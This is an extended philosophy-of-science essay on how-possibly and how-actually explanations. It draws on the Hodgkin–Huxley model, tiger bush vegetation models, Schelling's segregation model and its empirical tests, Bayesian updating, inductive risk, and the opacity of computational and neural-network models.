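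Hodgkin and Huxley had this picture in mind, but they warned that the success of their equations was no evidence for it. Biologists later found that potassium crosses the membrane through proteins with four similar parts, each of which responds to voltage. The picture was therefore already roughly right in 1952, when it had little support, and the later discoveries only made it credible.

The two scales can also describe a partial account of a real mechanism, which philosophers label differently. Persson counts it as one variety of how-possibly explanation, whereas in Craver's terms it is a how-actually account that is still a sketch.

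### What a model has to map onto

Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) argues that Hodgkin and Huxley's model was useful but was not an explanation. Their equations described how the membrane's conductance changes with voltage, but not what in the membrane changes it. David Kaplan (2011) generalised this idea into the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or 3M. Under 3M, a model explains a phenomenon to the extent that its variables correspond to identifiable parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism responsible, and the relations among the variables correspond to causal relations among those parts. In 1952, the voltage and the currents in Hodgkin and Huxley's equations met this requirement, but the variable *n* did not, because nobody could say what it stood for.

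A phenomenal model gives a mechanism's inputs and outputs but reveals nothing about what happens between them. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, compare it to the old joke that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", which merely restates the pill's effect. They add that 3M requires only some of the mechanism's details and does not imply that every added detail makes a model better. Kaplan was less careful in 2011, when he wrote that 3M fits the "highly plausible assumption" that more accurate and detailed models explain better.

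The requirement also applies only to some explanations. Siegel and Craver imagine that Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without mentioning molecules, yet it helps to explain the pop, because temperature really was a cause and the law shows how the volume would have differed at another temperature. But explaining why gases obey the law requires describing the molecules inside the balloon. 3M governs explanations like this, which show how a system's parts produce its behaviour. An explanation by earlier causes, such as the hair dryer, only has to cite real causes.

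Arnon Levy rejects Craver's verdict on the nerve fibre. In *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?*, he argues that Hodgkin and Huxley deliberately left molecular details out of their model, which lets it explain the behaviour of the whole cell as the combined result of many small events. Levy seems right about the spike, because the equations show that sodium rushing in drives the voltage up and potassium flowing out brings it down, and both flows are real. But Hodgkin and Huxley had only a conjecture about why the membrane lets more sodium or potassium through when the voltage changes, so Craver seems right about that question.

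### The puzzle of idealisation

If a how-actually explanation has to be true, models seem poorly suited to giving one, because nearly all of them contain idealisations. The philosopher Julian Reiss stated the problem for economics as three claims that are widely held but cannot all be true: economic models are false, they nevertheless explain, and only true accounts explain. He thought none of the proposed solutions worked.

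Michael Strevens maintains that only true accounts explain, but he applies this claim only to the part of the model that contains the difference-makers, the factors that affected whether the phenomenon occurred. The rest is idealisation, which is false if taken literally but indicates what made no difference. A physicist who treats ice as frictionless is in effect telling the reader that friction did not matter.

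Whether an idealisation is harmless depends on what one wants to explain. Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober call an idealisation harmless if correcting it would make little difference to the predicted value. Suppose a player hits a puck at 30 metres per second towards a goal 20 metres away, and friction slows it by half a metre per second every second. The puck would arrive after 0.667 seconds without friction and 0.670 seconds with it, so ignoring friction is harmless when explaining why the goalkeeper had so little time. But a model without friction can't explain why a puck that misses the goal eventually stops, since on frictionless ice it would slide until it hit something.

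Ernan McMullin also asked that theory justify any correction to a model, as it does when a physicist adds a term for friction. A modeller who adds an arbitrary number to get the right answer has not shown that the original model captured anything real.

Robert Batterman argues that some idealisations cannot be corrected without losing the explanation. When water drips from a tap, the neck of the drop thins until it breaks, and different liquids from taps of different widths all take the same shape at that moment. Physicists explain the common shape by treating the liquid as continuous. Their equations then have a singularity where the neck shrinks to nothing, which means that some quantity becomes infinite at that point. A real liquid is made of molecules and has no such point. In Batterman's view, a simulation that tracked every molecule would be closer to the truth but would not explain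 why the drops share a shape.

Bokulich makes a similar case for outright fictions. The spectra of atoms in strong magnetic fields have puzzling peaks, each corresponding to a closed orbit that an electron would follow under classical physics. According to quantum mechanics, electrons have no definite orbits, but physicists still explain the peaks by these orbits, knowing that they are fictional. Catherine Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, argues more generally that a good modeller ought to leave some truths out, because too much information hides patterns and many real regularities show up only under idealising assumptions.

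Gordon Belot objects that the physicists borrow only mathematics from classical mechanics. He argues that they could prove the same results within quantum mechanics, and classical orbits would not be part of the explanation. Batterman had already faced this objection about rainbows, which physicists explain with light rays even though light is a wave. He replied that without the physical picture of rays meeting raindrops, nobody would know how to set up the equations. His reply shows that the picture is needed to find the explanation, but perhaps not that it is part of the explanation.

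For Bokulich, a fiction explains only if the model captures how the phenomenon would change if circumstances were different, and if there is a justification for trusting the model for the purpose at hand. Schindler (2014), in *Explanatory fictions*, sees a tension between this demand for justification, which quantum theory has to meet, and her claim that the fictions explain in their own right. Bokulich replies that he conflates two ideas, since a fiction can give more insight than the quantum description and still depend on quantum theory for its justification. Her conditions make her view closer to Strevens's than it first appears, because both require something in the model to be true of the target. Strevens looks for this in the causes that the model describes, whereas Bokulich accepts a true pattern of dependence even if the entities that produce it in the model do not exist.

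Another response to Reiss's puzzle is to deny that highly idealised models explain anything actual. Discussions of this view usually start from a 2013 paper by Yasha Rohwer and Collin Rice about the hawk–dove game, a model of animals fighting over food or territory. "Hawks" fight until they win or are injured, while "doves" only make threats, and retreat from hawks. If the prize is worth 2 and an injury counts as −10, two hawks with even chances of winning average −4 each, while two doves average 1 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets nothing. If 20% of the animals are hawks, a hawk averages 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 2 = 0.8, and a dove averages 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Neither does better, so the mixture is stable, and most contests end without a fight.

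Biologists had wondered whether such restraint could evolve only because it benefits the species. The game shows that individual advantage could be enough. But it assumes an infinite, asexual population whose members are paired at random, and it represents no particular species. Rohwer and Rice concluded that models like this are meant to be explanatory but not to be explanations. Their later paper, *How Are Models and Explanations Related?*, distinguishes models that are explanations, or parts of them, from models that only produce understanding related to an explanation.

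This describes the hawk–dove game well, but it does not hold for all highly idealised models. Sullivan points out that Schelling's model can come to explain real segregation once researchers find evidence that preferences drive people's moves. That evidence would not make the model's squares and counters any more realistic, so its idealisations cannot be the reason it had only shown how segregation could possibly arise. The reason was that researchers did not know which dependencies in the model also hold in cities.

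### How the tiger bush got its stripes

In dry regions of Africa, Australia and Mexico, bands of plants alternate with bands of bare soil over many square kilometres. The pattern is often invisible from the ground, but from the air it looks like a tiger's coat, so it is called "tiger bush". The geologist W. A. Macfadyen reported it in 1950 from aerial photographs of British Somaliland, where he measured bands between 10 and 76 metres wide. *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes* (Bokulich 2014) draws on attempts to explain the pattern and argues that philosophers have drawn the line between how-possibly and how-actually explanations in the wrong place.

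The obvious causes do not explain the stripes of vegetation in tiger bush. Lefever and Lejeune (1997), in *On the Origin of Tiger Bush*, point out that rain does not vary over distances of 10 to 100 metres and that hardly anyone lived at most of the sites. Differences in the underlying soil cannot be responsible either, because some stripes move uphill while the soil stays in place. The bands may consist of grass, shrubs or trees, and they grow on both sand and clay.

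Ecologists have long suspected that the plants redistribute the water. Rain runs off the hard crust of the bare ground and soaks in where there are plants. *Vegetation Pattern Formation in Drylands* (Gandhi, Iams and colleagues, 2019) describes measurements from Sudan in which rain penetrated 10 to 15 centimetres into bare ground and 30 to 40 centimetres under grass. The plants at the top of a band take most of the water from uphill, so those at the bottom die, and the ground below stays bare until enough runoff collects for another band. New plants grow at the moist upper edge, so the band moves uphill.

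Klausmeier (1999), in *Regular and Irregular Patterns in Semiarid Vegetation*, turned this story into two equations, one for water *w* and one for plants *n* (no relation to the *n* in the nerve fibre):

∂w/∂t = a − w − wn² + v ∂w/∂x

∂n/∂t = wn² − mn + ∂²n/∂x² + ∂²n/∂y²

The left-hand sides are rates of change over time. Rain adds water at the rate *a*, evaporation removes it in proportion to *w*, and plants take it up at the rate *wn*². Plant density is squared because plants help water soak in, so doubling the density quadruples uptake. The last term of the first equation moves water downhill at speed *v*. In the second equation, plants grow by the amount of water they take up, die at the rate *m*, and spread slowly in every direction. If rainfall drops below a critical level on a slope, an even cover of plants becomes unstable and breaks up into stripes that move uphill.

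Klausmeier compared the stripes from the equations with those in the field:

| Stripes | Quantity | Klausmeier's model | Field observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | Spacing | 23–67 m | 70–190 m |
| Trees | Uphill movement per year | 0.4–0.6 m | 0.15–0.3 m |
| Grass | Spacing | 8.1–28 m | 1–40 m |
| Grass | Uphill movement per year | 1.4–1.9 m | 0.3–1.5 m |

He rightly claimed agreement only to within an order of magnitude, since the ranges for trees do not overlap. He also had to choose plausible values for some quantities that nobody had measured.

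Lefever and Lejeune's model has no variable for water. Plant density at each point increases through reproduction, which nearby plants help by shading and loosening the soil, and is limited by competition from plants further away. If the competition extends far enough beyond the range of this help, stripes form even on flat, uniform ground. In Klausmeier's model, regular stripes form only on slopes, while flat ground develops irregular patches where tiny differences in height collect water. Klausmeier classed Lefever and Lejeune's model as phenomenological because it omits water, which he thought was responsible for the patterns.

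The two models explain the stripes by different mechanisms, yet both produce convincing ones. Gandhi and colleagues say this is unsurprising because, near the point where an even cover becomes unstable, the possible patterns depend mainly on the type of instability and the symmetries of the system, and hardly at all on the details. A realistic simulated image is therefore weak evidence for any one set of equations.

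But in both models plants help their close neighbours and compete with more distant ones, a combination that researchers often trace to Alan Turing's 1952 work on patterns in chemistry. Bokulich argues that scientists can have a how-actually explanation at this abstract level while every detailed version of it remains a how-possibly explanation. On her account, an explanation is actual if the mechanism in the model is the one operating in nature, regardless of how detailed the model is. She adds that scientists usually find it easier to establish the abstract mechanism than any particular version of it.

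Logic partly explains why a scientist can be more confident of an abstract mechanism than of any detailed model that includes it. Suppose an ecologist gives three detailed models of a hillside chances of 50%, 30% and 10% of being right. At most one of them can be right, and all three involve local help and distant competition. She should then be at least 90% confident of that abstract mechanism, though she gives no detailed model more than a 50% chance.

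By the same logic, an explanation with almost no content can be nearly certain. "Something about the plants and their surroundings makes stripes" is almost certainly true, but it explains no more than a dormitive virtue does. The abstract account of tiger bush avoids this problem because it could be false, and it apparently is false for some stripes. Gandhi and colleagues report that researchers attribute similar-looking bands in Utah, Jordan and Mauritania more to wind-blown material. They also warn that the mathematics behind the abstract account strictly holds only for faint patterns, whereas real bands alternate with bare soil. The case for the abstract account in Niger or Somalia rests largely on ecologists' observations of water and plants there.

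Bokulich argues against Craver, who wrote in 2006 that a how-actually model must correctly characterise the details of the mechanism. Craver's two scales already allow a sketch to be true, so he and Bokulich may disagree less than she suggests about what makes a model actual. They still disagree about whether the abstract account is an unfinished version of something better. Bokulich thinks it can be exactly what is needed to explain why stripes appear on so many soils and with so many kinds of plant. Adding the properties of one soil would make the explanation less general without improving it.

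### One city and many cities

Someone who asks why a hillside has stripes of vegetation may want to know why the plants grow in stripes rather than as an even cover, or why the stripes are 60 metres apart rather than 120. We may be able to explain the first by saying that plants help their near neighbours and compete with more distant ones. To explain the second, we need to know the slope, the rainfall and the kind of plant, and we need a model that gets their effects right.

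Sullivan's two questions about segregation differ in a similar way. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) notes that a mechanistic model can explain a particular event when combined with the event's starting conditions. To explain a regularity, the model has to apply to all the systems that display it, so it must be at least somewhat abstract. In the row of fourteen squares, explaining why the B on square 14 ended up on square 2 requires the original arrangement and the order of moves. An explanation of why the types separated can leave out the order, since they also separated when each pass started from the other end.

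The question "Why are cities segregated?" is about a pattern found in places with different laws, incomes and histories. An answer based on Schelling's model would have to show that preferences for similar neighbours affect where people live in many of these places, and are strong enough to produce segregation there. A single city segregated entirely by law would not refute the answer.

Answering "Why is this city segregated?" requires evidence that residents' preferences made a difference in that city. Suppose residents have the preferences and would act on them, but an ordinance long ago assigned each group its own streets. The groups would live in the same places without those preferences, so by Strevens's standard the preferences do not explain the segregation. If the city repeals the ordinance and the groups stay apart for another fifty years, the preferences may well explain the continued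 segregation.

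## How evidence turns a possible explanation into an actual one

Unlike an ordinance, a preference about neighbours may leave no record in a city's archives. Sullivan points out that when Schelling published his model, nobody had evidence that such preferences helped to segregate any real city. The model therefore had high link uncertainty, which is a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target. To reduce this uncertainty, researchers have to show that the causes or dependencies in the model also operate in the target.

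Link uncertainty comes in degrees. For Schelling's model, it shrinks as researchers gather more and better evidence that preferences affect where people live, and it grows if they find another cause that would have overridden those preferences. What counts as good evidence depends on the field. For Deep Patient, the network that predicts diseases from medical records, Sullivan suggests clinical trials, studies that follow patients over long periods, or further statistical models that check the same patterns.

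Running Schelling's program again does not reduce link uncertainty, because the program would produce the same clusters whether preferences or laws caused the segregation in real cities. The evidence has to come from outside the model. Sullivan allows exceptions, since a model that explains a mathematical or structural dependence may need something other than empirical evidence.

Sullivan argues that the explanation needs the model as well as the outside evidence. A survey can show that people want some neighbours of their own group, but not why such modest demands would separate a whole city. She also claims that the model explained nothing until we had the evidence, which seems too strong. Like Hodgkin and Huxley's picture of the membrane, the model could have been right about some city before anyone had good reason to believe it.

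### A worked example

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, shows why some findings reduce link uncertainty and others do not. In this invented example, a researcher thinks that exactly one of three causes segregated a city. She gives preferences a probability of 0.4, discrimination 0.4 and differences in income 0.2. Schelling thought that these causes mix, but treating them as exclusive keeps the arithmetic simple.

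To revise these probabilities, she multiplies each one by how probable a new finding would be if that cause were the right one. She then divides each product by the total of the products, so that the results add up to 1. Her first finding is a map showing that the city is segregated. If this finding would be equally probable under each cause, say 0.9, the products are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.18. Dividing them by their total, 0.9, gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 again, so she has learned nothing about the cause.

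Next she comes across a finding that is four times as probable if preferences are the cause as it is under either rival:

| Cause | Probability before | Probability of the finding, given this cause | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Discrimination | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Income | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The same arithmetic can represent what Schelling's model contributed. Suppose that before 1971 the researcher thought mild preferences had only a 0.1 chance of segregating a city, against 0.9 for each of the other causes. Seeing the map would then have lowered her probability for preferences from 0.4 to about 0.07. After studying the checkerboard, she changes the 0.1 to 0.9, which brings her probability for preferences back to 0.4. The model has removed a reason for dismissing preferences, but it cannot raise their probability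 above 0.4.

### Changing the model's assumptions

Modellers often test a result by varying the model's assumptions, and they call it robust if it survives. In *Tipping and Residential Segregation*, Zhang (2011) gave every agent a preference for a mixed neighbourhood, and the board still ended up completely segregated almost all of the time. In *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model*, Clark and Fossett (2008) describe another of Zhang's models, which adds house prices. White agents slightly prefer white neighbours, black agents do not care, and agents sometimes make moves that leave them worse off, and segregation emerges again. Clark and Fossett also run their own simulation, in which households from three ethnic groups give equal weight to the quality of a home, the average income of the area and its ethnic mix. They conclude that preferences like those people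 state in surveys could still produce segregation.

*Rapid migrations and dynamics of citizen response* describes Schelling's model as robust to how one defines a neighbourhood, what the agents prefer and how they choose where to go. This is hard to reconcile with Hayes's results, which depended heavily on the threshold and sometimes on the rule for choosing an empty square. Some clustering appears under many sets of rules, but the amount seems much less robust.

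A robust result does not depend on one arbitrary assumption. In the example, robustness gives the researcher more confidence that mild preferences would segregate a city with a probability of about 0.9, but no reason to think that they did. Every variant assumes that at least some households act on preferences about their neighbours, so their agreement can't show that real households do.

Sullivan (2022) argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that researchers who only want to establish a strong statistical correlation may be able to check it by seeing whether several models agree, but that a causal claim needs more traditional empirical research.

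### Asking people what they want

Besides the checkerboard, Schelling modelled a single neighbourhood that anyone could enter or leave. Each person has a limit on how many members of the other group they will accept for each member of their own. A tolerance schedule lists these limits from the most tolerant person to the least. In the seminar notes *Parable of the Polygons*, loikein (2017) works through a case with 100 white people and 50 black people. In both groups, the most tolerant person accepts up to two members of the other group for each member of their own, and the limits fall in a straight line from there.

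Suppose the limits fall to zero, and the 25 most tolerant black people live in the neighbourhood. The least tolerant of them accepts one white resident for each black one, so all 25 are content with up to 25 white neighbours. If 20 or 30 black people live there, they are all content with up to 24. So while there are more than 25 white residents, at least one black resident wants to leave, and each departure makes things worse for those who remain. The only stable outcomes are 100 white residents with no black ones, or 50 black residents with no white ones.

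Schelling made up the straight line, and the geographer W. A. V. Clark replaced it with survey answers in *Residential Preferences and Neighborhood Racial Segregation* (1991). According to loikein, the answers came from a telephone survey in five American cities in the late 1980s, covering black and white residents in four of them and also Hispanic residents in Los Angeles. The interviewers asked people to imagine they had found a nice home they could afford, then asked what mixture of neighbours they would prefer. Specifying an affordable home was a sensible way to keep income out of the answers. The resulting schedules differed in shape from Schelling's, but Clark found that they still made a stable mixture unlikely.

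People may not act on what they tell an interviewer. Clark (1992), in *Residential preferences and residential choices in a multiethnic context*, compared stated preferences with behaviour among four ethnic groups in Los Angeles. All four strongly preferred neighbours of their own group. White residents were the most inclined to avoid other groups' neighbourhoods, but they were not the only ones who did. People often acted on their stated preferences, but those who said they had none also mostly chose neighbourhoods of their own group. They may have been hiding a preference they thought unacceptable. But if they were telling the truth, something other than preference led them there, which counts against Schelling's explanation. Sullivan seems about right to cite both of Clark's studies as "limited evidence" that preferences actually cause segregation.

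Clark and Fossett report a later Los Angeles survey in which people filled in the houses around their own in an ideal neighbourhood. Among black respondents, 60% wanted at least three of their eight nearest neighbours to be of their own group, as did 66% of Hispanic, 72% of white and 75% of Asian respondents. The 30% rule also requires at least three for an agent with eight neighbours, but that is the least the agent will accept, whereas the respondents described their ideal. Someone whose ideal is four neighbours of their own group might stay with only one. The survey shows that many people have preferences of the kind Schelling imagined, but not what their thresholds are.

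Even a preference for an equal mix can separate people. In surveys, black Americans most often choose a neighbourhood that is half black and half white. If all the black households in a city of 20 black and 80 white households live in evenly mixed neighbourhoods, 20 white households live there with them, and the other 60 live in neighbourhoods with no black households. Clark and Fossett call this the paradox of weak minority preferences.

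They admit that neither those who stress preferences nor those who stress discrimination can measure the effect of their favoured cause in real cities. Researchers have therefore recently asked whether preferences could produce and sustain segregation without discrimination. Thirty-seven years after Schelling's paper, they were still asking a how-possibly question, although they now took the preferences from surveys.

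The surveys also do not show why people have these preferences. Some may want neighbours of their own group because they expect hostility from others, in which case the preference results from discrimination. Bobo and Zubrinsky, in *Attitudes on Residential Integration*, consider whether such attitudes come from prejudice, attachment to one's own group, or assumptions about other groups' social class. Clark and Fossett point out that the origin of a preference makes no difference to the pattern it produces. That is true in a simulation, but the origin matters to anyone who wants to know what would undo segregation.

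### Predictions on which rivals differ

Schelling's work implies that a neighbourhood can tip, meaning that white residents leave rapidly once the minority share passes a critical point. In *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, the economists David Card, Alexandre Mas and Jesse Rothstein looked for this pattern in American census data from 1970 to 2000. They compared neighbourhoods just below a possible tipping point with those just above it, which should be alike in most other ways, and looked for a sudden change between the two groups. They found tipping-like behaviour in most cities, at minority shares between 5% and 20%. The sudden changes remained after they allowed for a wide variety of other neighbourhood characteristics.

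Gradual sorting by income would not obviously produce a sudden break, so the finding favours preferences as the explanation. It less clearly favours *mild* preferences, since these neighbourhoods tipped while still at least 80% white. A neighbourhood can tip before most residents object, because a few early departures can set off others. Still, a strong aversion to black neighbours would explain the figures at least as well as the 30% rule.

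*Distinguishing Causes of Neighborhood Racial Change* (Bayer, Casey and colleagues, 2025) tested preferences more directly. It compared homeowners who got a new neighbour of a different race next door with homeowners whose new neighbour lived slightly further along the same block. People on one block generally share the same schools, shops and housing market, so these are unlikely to explain a difference between the two groups. Both black and white homeowners were more likely to move if the newcomer lived next door, even after accounting for income.

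Neither differences in income nor discrimination by banks gives an obvious reason why a distance of a few doors should matter, so the result is the kind of finding that raised preferences to 0.73 in the invented example. It also counts against dismissing race. Bayer and colleagues noted in 2022 that the spread of gentrification had led some to think race was now of secondary importance. But the result does not show how much of a city's segregation comes from such moves, and a study of homeowners who leave misses families whom a bank or an estate agent kept from buying on that block.

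Across a whole city, it is hard to tell whether people choose a neighbourhood for its residents or for something else that attracts the same residents, such as a good school. *Preferences over the Racial Composition of Neighborhoods* (Davis, Gregory and Hartley, 2023) addressed this by comparing similar neighbourhoods in different metropolitan areas, 197 in all. An earlier version, *Preferences over Race, the Inherent Instability of Neighborhoods in the United States* (2022), reports that many households prefer neighbours of their own group.

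Prices can also help to tell organised discrimination from the separate decisions of households, and *Distinguishing racial preferences in the housing market* describes research that uses them this way. In Zhang's model with house prices, white households pay more for housing, and more homes stand empty where black households are concentrated. If landlords and sellers shut black families out of most of a city, one would expect the opposite, because those families would have to compete for the few homes open to them.

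In her review *Racial Residential Segregation in American Cities*, Boustan weighs three possible causes of segregation: black households may choose to live apart, white residents may act together to exclude them, or individual white households may leave mixed neighbourhoods. She judges the last the most important. Farrell (2008), in *Collective Action and Racial Segregation*, quotes a colleague's objection that people have historically actively enforced and collectively sustained segregation, rather than producing it through innocuous choices. Both may be right if organised exclusion first drew the boundaries between neighbourhoods and individual moves later maintained them. On present evidence, preferences about neighbours are one actual cause of segregation in American cities. The evidence does not show that mild preferences alone produced it, as they do on the checkerboard.

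### Changing the cause

An intervention deliberately changes a supposed cause to see whether the effect changes too. The United States prohibited racial discrimination in housing in 1968, but segregation between black and white Americans has declined only modestly since then, as Maria Krysan and Reynolds Farley note in *The Residential Preferences of Blacks*. Some researchers therefore suggested that segregation persists because black people prefer to live apart. But the law is a poor test of that idea, because banning discrimination does not end it, and a family that could not buy a house in 1960 because of discrimination may still have had less money in 1990.

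A successful intervention can also mislead. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, recalls that many people once blamed epidemics on miasma, or bad air. Foul-smelling places did have more disease, and cleaning them up often improved health. But cleaning a street removes microbes as well as smells, so the improvement did not show which of them caused the disease. To tell two causes apart, an intervention has to change one without changing the other. The evidence that favoured germs came from comparisons of people with different water supplies during cholera outbreaks, laboratory cultures of microbes, and inoculation experiments.

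Researchers can change any part of a neural network, but they can't change the preferences of a city's residents and watch what happens. In research on segregation, the closest thing to an intervention is perhaps the arrival of a next-door neighbour.

### Eliminating the rivals

Verreault-Julien's comparison of a haematologist and a layperson draws on a real case of elimination. Some people who received AstraZeneca's vaccine in the winter and spring of 2021 developed blood clots. Scientists at first thought it unlikely that the vaccine was responsible, but they could not rule it out. Further data supported the view that the vaccine was responsible.

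It was still unclear what in the vaccine was responsible. The haematologist, Sabine Eichinger of the Medical University of Vienna, said it could be the vector, an additive or something in the production process. The vector is a modified adenovirus (a type of virus that often causes colds) that carries the vaccine's genetic instructions into cells. Modelling and experiments published later in 2021 pointed to the vector, which helped to rule out the other two. In 2023 Verreault-Julien still called the vector only the "likely suspect".

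Naming the viral vector as the cause gives only a sketch of a mechanism, in Craver's sense. A full explanation would have to include how the vector leads to clots and why it did so in only a few recipients.

Elimination can identify the right cause only if that cause is on the list. In the invented example, ruling out income would leave preferences and discrimination at 0.5 each, and ruling out discrimination as well would make preferences certain, but only on the assumption that there are just three possible causes. If the researcher instead sets aside 0.1 for causes she hasn't thought of, and reduces the others to 0.36, 0.36 and 0.18, ruling out both rivals leaves preferences at 0.78. The case for the vector is stronger than elimination alone would make it, because some of the evidence concerned the vector itself.

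### When several mechanisms fit all the data

Scientists seldom observe a cause directly and have to rely on proxies, such as the smell of a street or the colour of a seed. McCormick argues that many different mechanisms can produce the same proxies, and that collecting more observations of the same kind does not help to choose between them. The researcher with the map had this problem, since maps of a hundred equally segregated cities would not have changed her probabilities.

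McCormick illustrates this with Gregor Mendel's peas. Mendel crossed a line with round yellow seeds and a line with wrinkled green ones. The offspring were all round and yellow. When he bred from these hybrids, all four combinations of shape and colour appeared, in proportions of about 9:3:3:1. To explain this, Mendel proposed that each parent passes on one hereditary factor for shape and one for colour, independently of each other. McCormick compares this explanation with a deliberately silly rival in which inheritance plays no part. Each seed instead gets its shape and colour from two tosses of a weighted coin, with a three-in-four chance of round and a three-in-four chance of yellow.

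The accounts agree exactly about the hybrids' offspring. They come apart if one crosses a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant, which geneticists call a testcross:

| Seeds | Two hybrids, both accounts | Testcross, Mendel | Testcross, coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round yellow | 56.25% | 25% | 56.25% |
| Round green | 18.75% | 25% | 18.75% |
| Wrinkled yellow | 18.75% | 25% | 18.75% |
| Wrinkled green | 6.25% | 25% | 6.25% |

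McCormick simulated 6,000 offspring of hybrids, but neither these nor 6 million more could distinguish Mendel's account from the coin-toss account. A testcross with 1,200 offspring easily would, because Mendel's account predicts about 300 wrinkled green seeds and the coin-toss account predicts about 75.

McCormick then trained 60 small neural networks on the hybrids' offspring alone and used them to predict the result of a testcross. Among the networks that did about equally well on the crosses they were trained on, the predictions differed from their average by 0.095, summed over the four kinds of seed. For networks trained with several kinds of cross, each labelled, the figure was 0.029. This closer agreement is unsurprising, since the second group's training data included testcrosses. But the disagreement in the first group shows that good predictions about one kind of cross were not enough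 to determine the result of another.

One could reject the coin tosses because Mendel's account is simpler or more plausible. In Bayesian terms, this means giving Mendel's account a higher probability before looking at the data. McCormick does not object, so long as scientists state that the preference for simplicity is an assumption and mention the alternatives it excludes. McCormick also accepts that partial evidence is useful, because it can rule out some mechanisms even when several remain. The mistake is to present one of the remaining mechanisms as a discovery. McCormick worries that large language models make this mistake easier, because they can quickly turn a set of mechanisms that all fit the data into one fluent story.

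### How much evidence is enough

Evidence rarely makes an explanation certain, so researchers have to decide whether to accept one that may be wrong. Philosophers call the risk of making the wrong decision "inductive risk". In her paper on the subject, Sullivan argues that the more harm an error would do, the more evidence we should demand that a model captures real dependencies in its target.

Sullivan compares two neural networks. One distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles, and doctors already have good reasons to link a mole's appearance to cancer. The other predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, and its makers offered its success as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence orientation. The supposed link between faces and orientation is scientifically controversial, which is reason enough to want more evidence. Sullivan thinks the standard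 of evidence should be higher still because people have used theories that infer character from faces to justify racism, sexism and eugenics, and because gay people still face discrimination around the world.

A simple rule from decision theory gives a probability threshold for accepting an explanation. As Clark and Fossett observe, fair-housing law can act against discrimination but not against private preferences, so a government that wrongly blamed preferences for segregation might stop enforcing that law. If this mistake would be nine times as harmful as wrongly refusing to blame preferences, the government does better on average by accepting the preference explanation only if its probability is above 0.9. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 0.5. The probability of 0.73 from the invented example exceeds only the lower threshold. A second, independent finding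 of the same strength would raise it to 0.91, just above the higher one.

The harm affects how much evidence the government needs, but not whether preferences actually segregated the city. A critic of Sullivan might therefore say that scientists should report the 0.73 and leave the decision to others. This requires scientists to reach the number without making value judgements, and Sullivan gives a reason to doubt that they always can. In 2020, Emma Pierson and colleagues studied whether American police stops are racially biased, using records that gave each driver's race as the officer perceived it. The researchers thought this could introduce errors, and suggested having drivers report their own race or a third person judge it from the licence photograph. These methods might give different answers about bias. Sullivan argues that choosing among them already involves social and political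 judgements about what race is and which errors are acceptable.

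## Must we know how a model works to explain with it?

Researchers have used surveys, census figures and records of house moves to find out whether people's preferences about their neighbors cause segregation in cities. They did not need to know how a computer runs Schelling's model, but they knew what to look for because Schelling wrote the supposed cause into his rules. The makers of a deep neural network, by contrast, often do not know what its predictions depend on. Philosophers disagree about whether this lack of knowledge prevents anyone from using the network to explain the world.

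A model is opaque to its users if they do not know its relevant workings or cannot follow them. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel gives an example from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Its detectors register 600 million collisions a second, and physicists keep about 100 of them. One group considered making the selection with neural networks, which would be faster than the existing procedure. But nobody could reconstruct why a network had kept one collision and discarded another, and some physicists called the change "a nightmare".

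### Two ways to compute a factorial

Sullivan argues that not knowing how a model works is often harmless, and her simplest example is a program that computes factorials. The factorial of 4, written 4!, is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24. A recursive program treats 4! as 4 times 3!, then 3! as 3 times 2!, and so on, and does no multiplying until it reaches 1. An iterative program keeps a running product and a counter. At each step it multiplies the product by the counter, then adds 1 to the counter, stopping when the counter passes 4.

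| Recursive program | Iterative program |
|---|---|
| 4 × 3! | product 1, counter 1 |
| 4 × (3 × 2!) | product 1, counter 2 |
| 4 × (3 × (2 × 1!)) | product 2, counter 3 |
| 4 × (3 × (2 × 1)) | product 6, counter 4 |
| 4 × (3 × 2) | product 24, counter 5 |
| 4 × 6 | |
| 24 | |

A climate scientist whose model needs a factorial does not have to know whether an iterative or a recursive program computed it, since both give the same answer. Sullivan calls the program an implementation black box for the scientist, who knows what task it performs but not how. An engineer might care about the difference, and Sullivan suggests choosing the iterative program if one has to track the state of the computation partway through.

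Black boxes also come in levels, because each step of a program usually has steps of its own. Someone who can read every line of the iterative program may not know how the computer multiplies two numbers. Someone who knows all of Schelling's rules still cannot foresee which counters will move in a long run. At the highest level, we know only the inputs and outputs. Sullivan says that if all we knew about Schelling's model was that scattered dots go in and clustered dots come out, we could hardly use it to explain segregation or anything else. But background knowledge can keep even this level of opacity from being an obstacle, as when someone who already knows what a factorial is uses a black box that computes factorials.

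### Creel's three kinds of transparency

Creel divides the subject differently, by what a user might want to know about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, the program follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run of the program, including which hardware and data were used. Creel argues that one can have any of these without the others.

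Climate models often lack functional transparency. Programmers join many smaller models and use local fixes that have no theoretical justification to make them work. The whole model may appear to follow a tidy algorithm, but the fixes have altered it.

When cosmologists compared two standard software packages that were supposed to compute the same thing, they found coding errors that nobody had noticed and realized that they lacked structural transparency.

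Cosmic rays can corrupt the data stored on a balloon-borne telescope during a flight, and reading the code would not reveal the corruption. Creel treats biased data as a problem of run transparency too. Some courts use programs that predict from past arrests whether a defendant will reoffend. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one race for the same crime, the predictions will be skewed, but neither the algorithm nor the code will reveal the bias.

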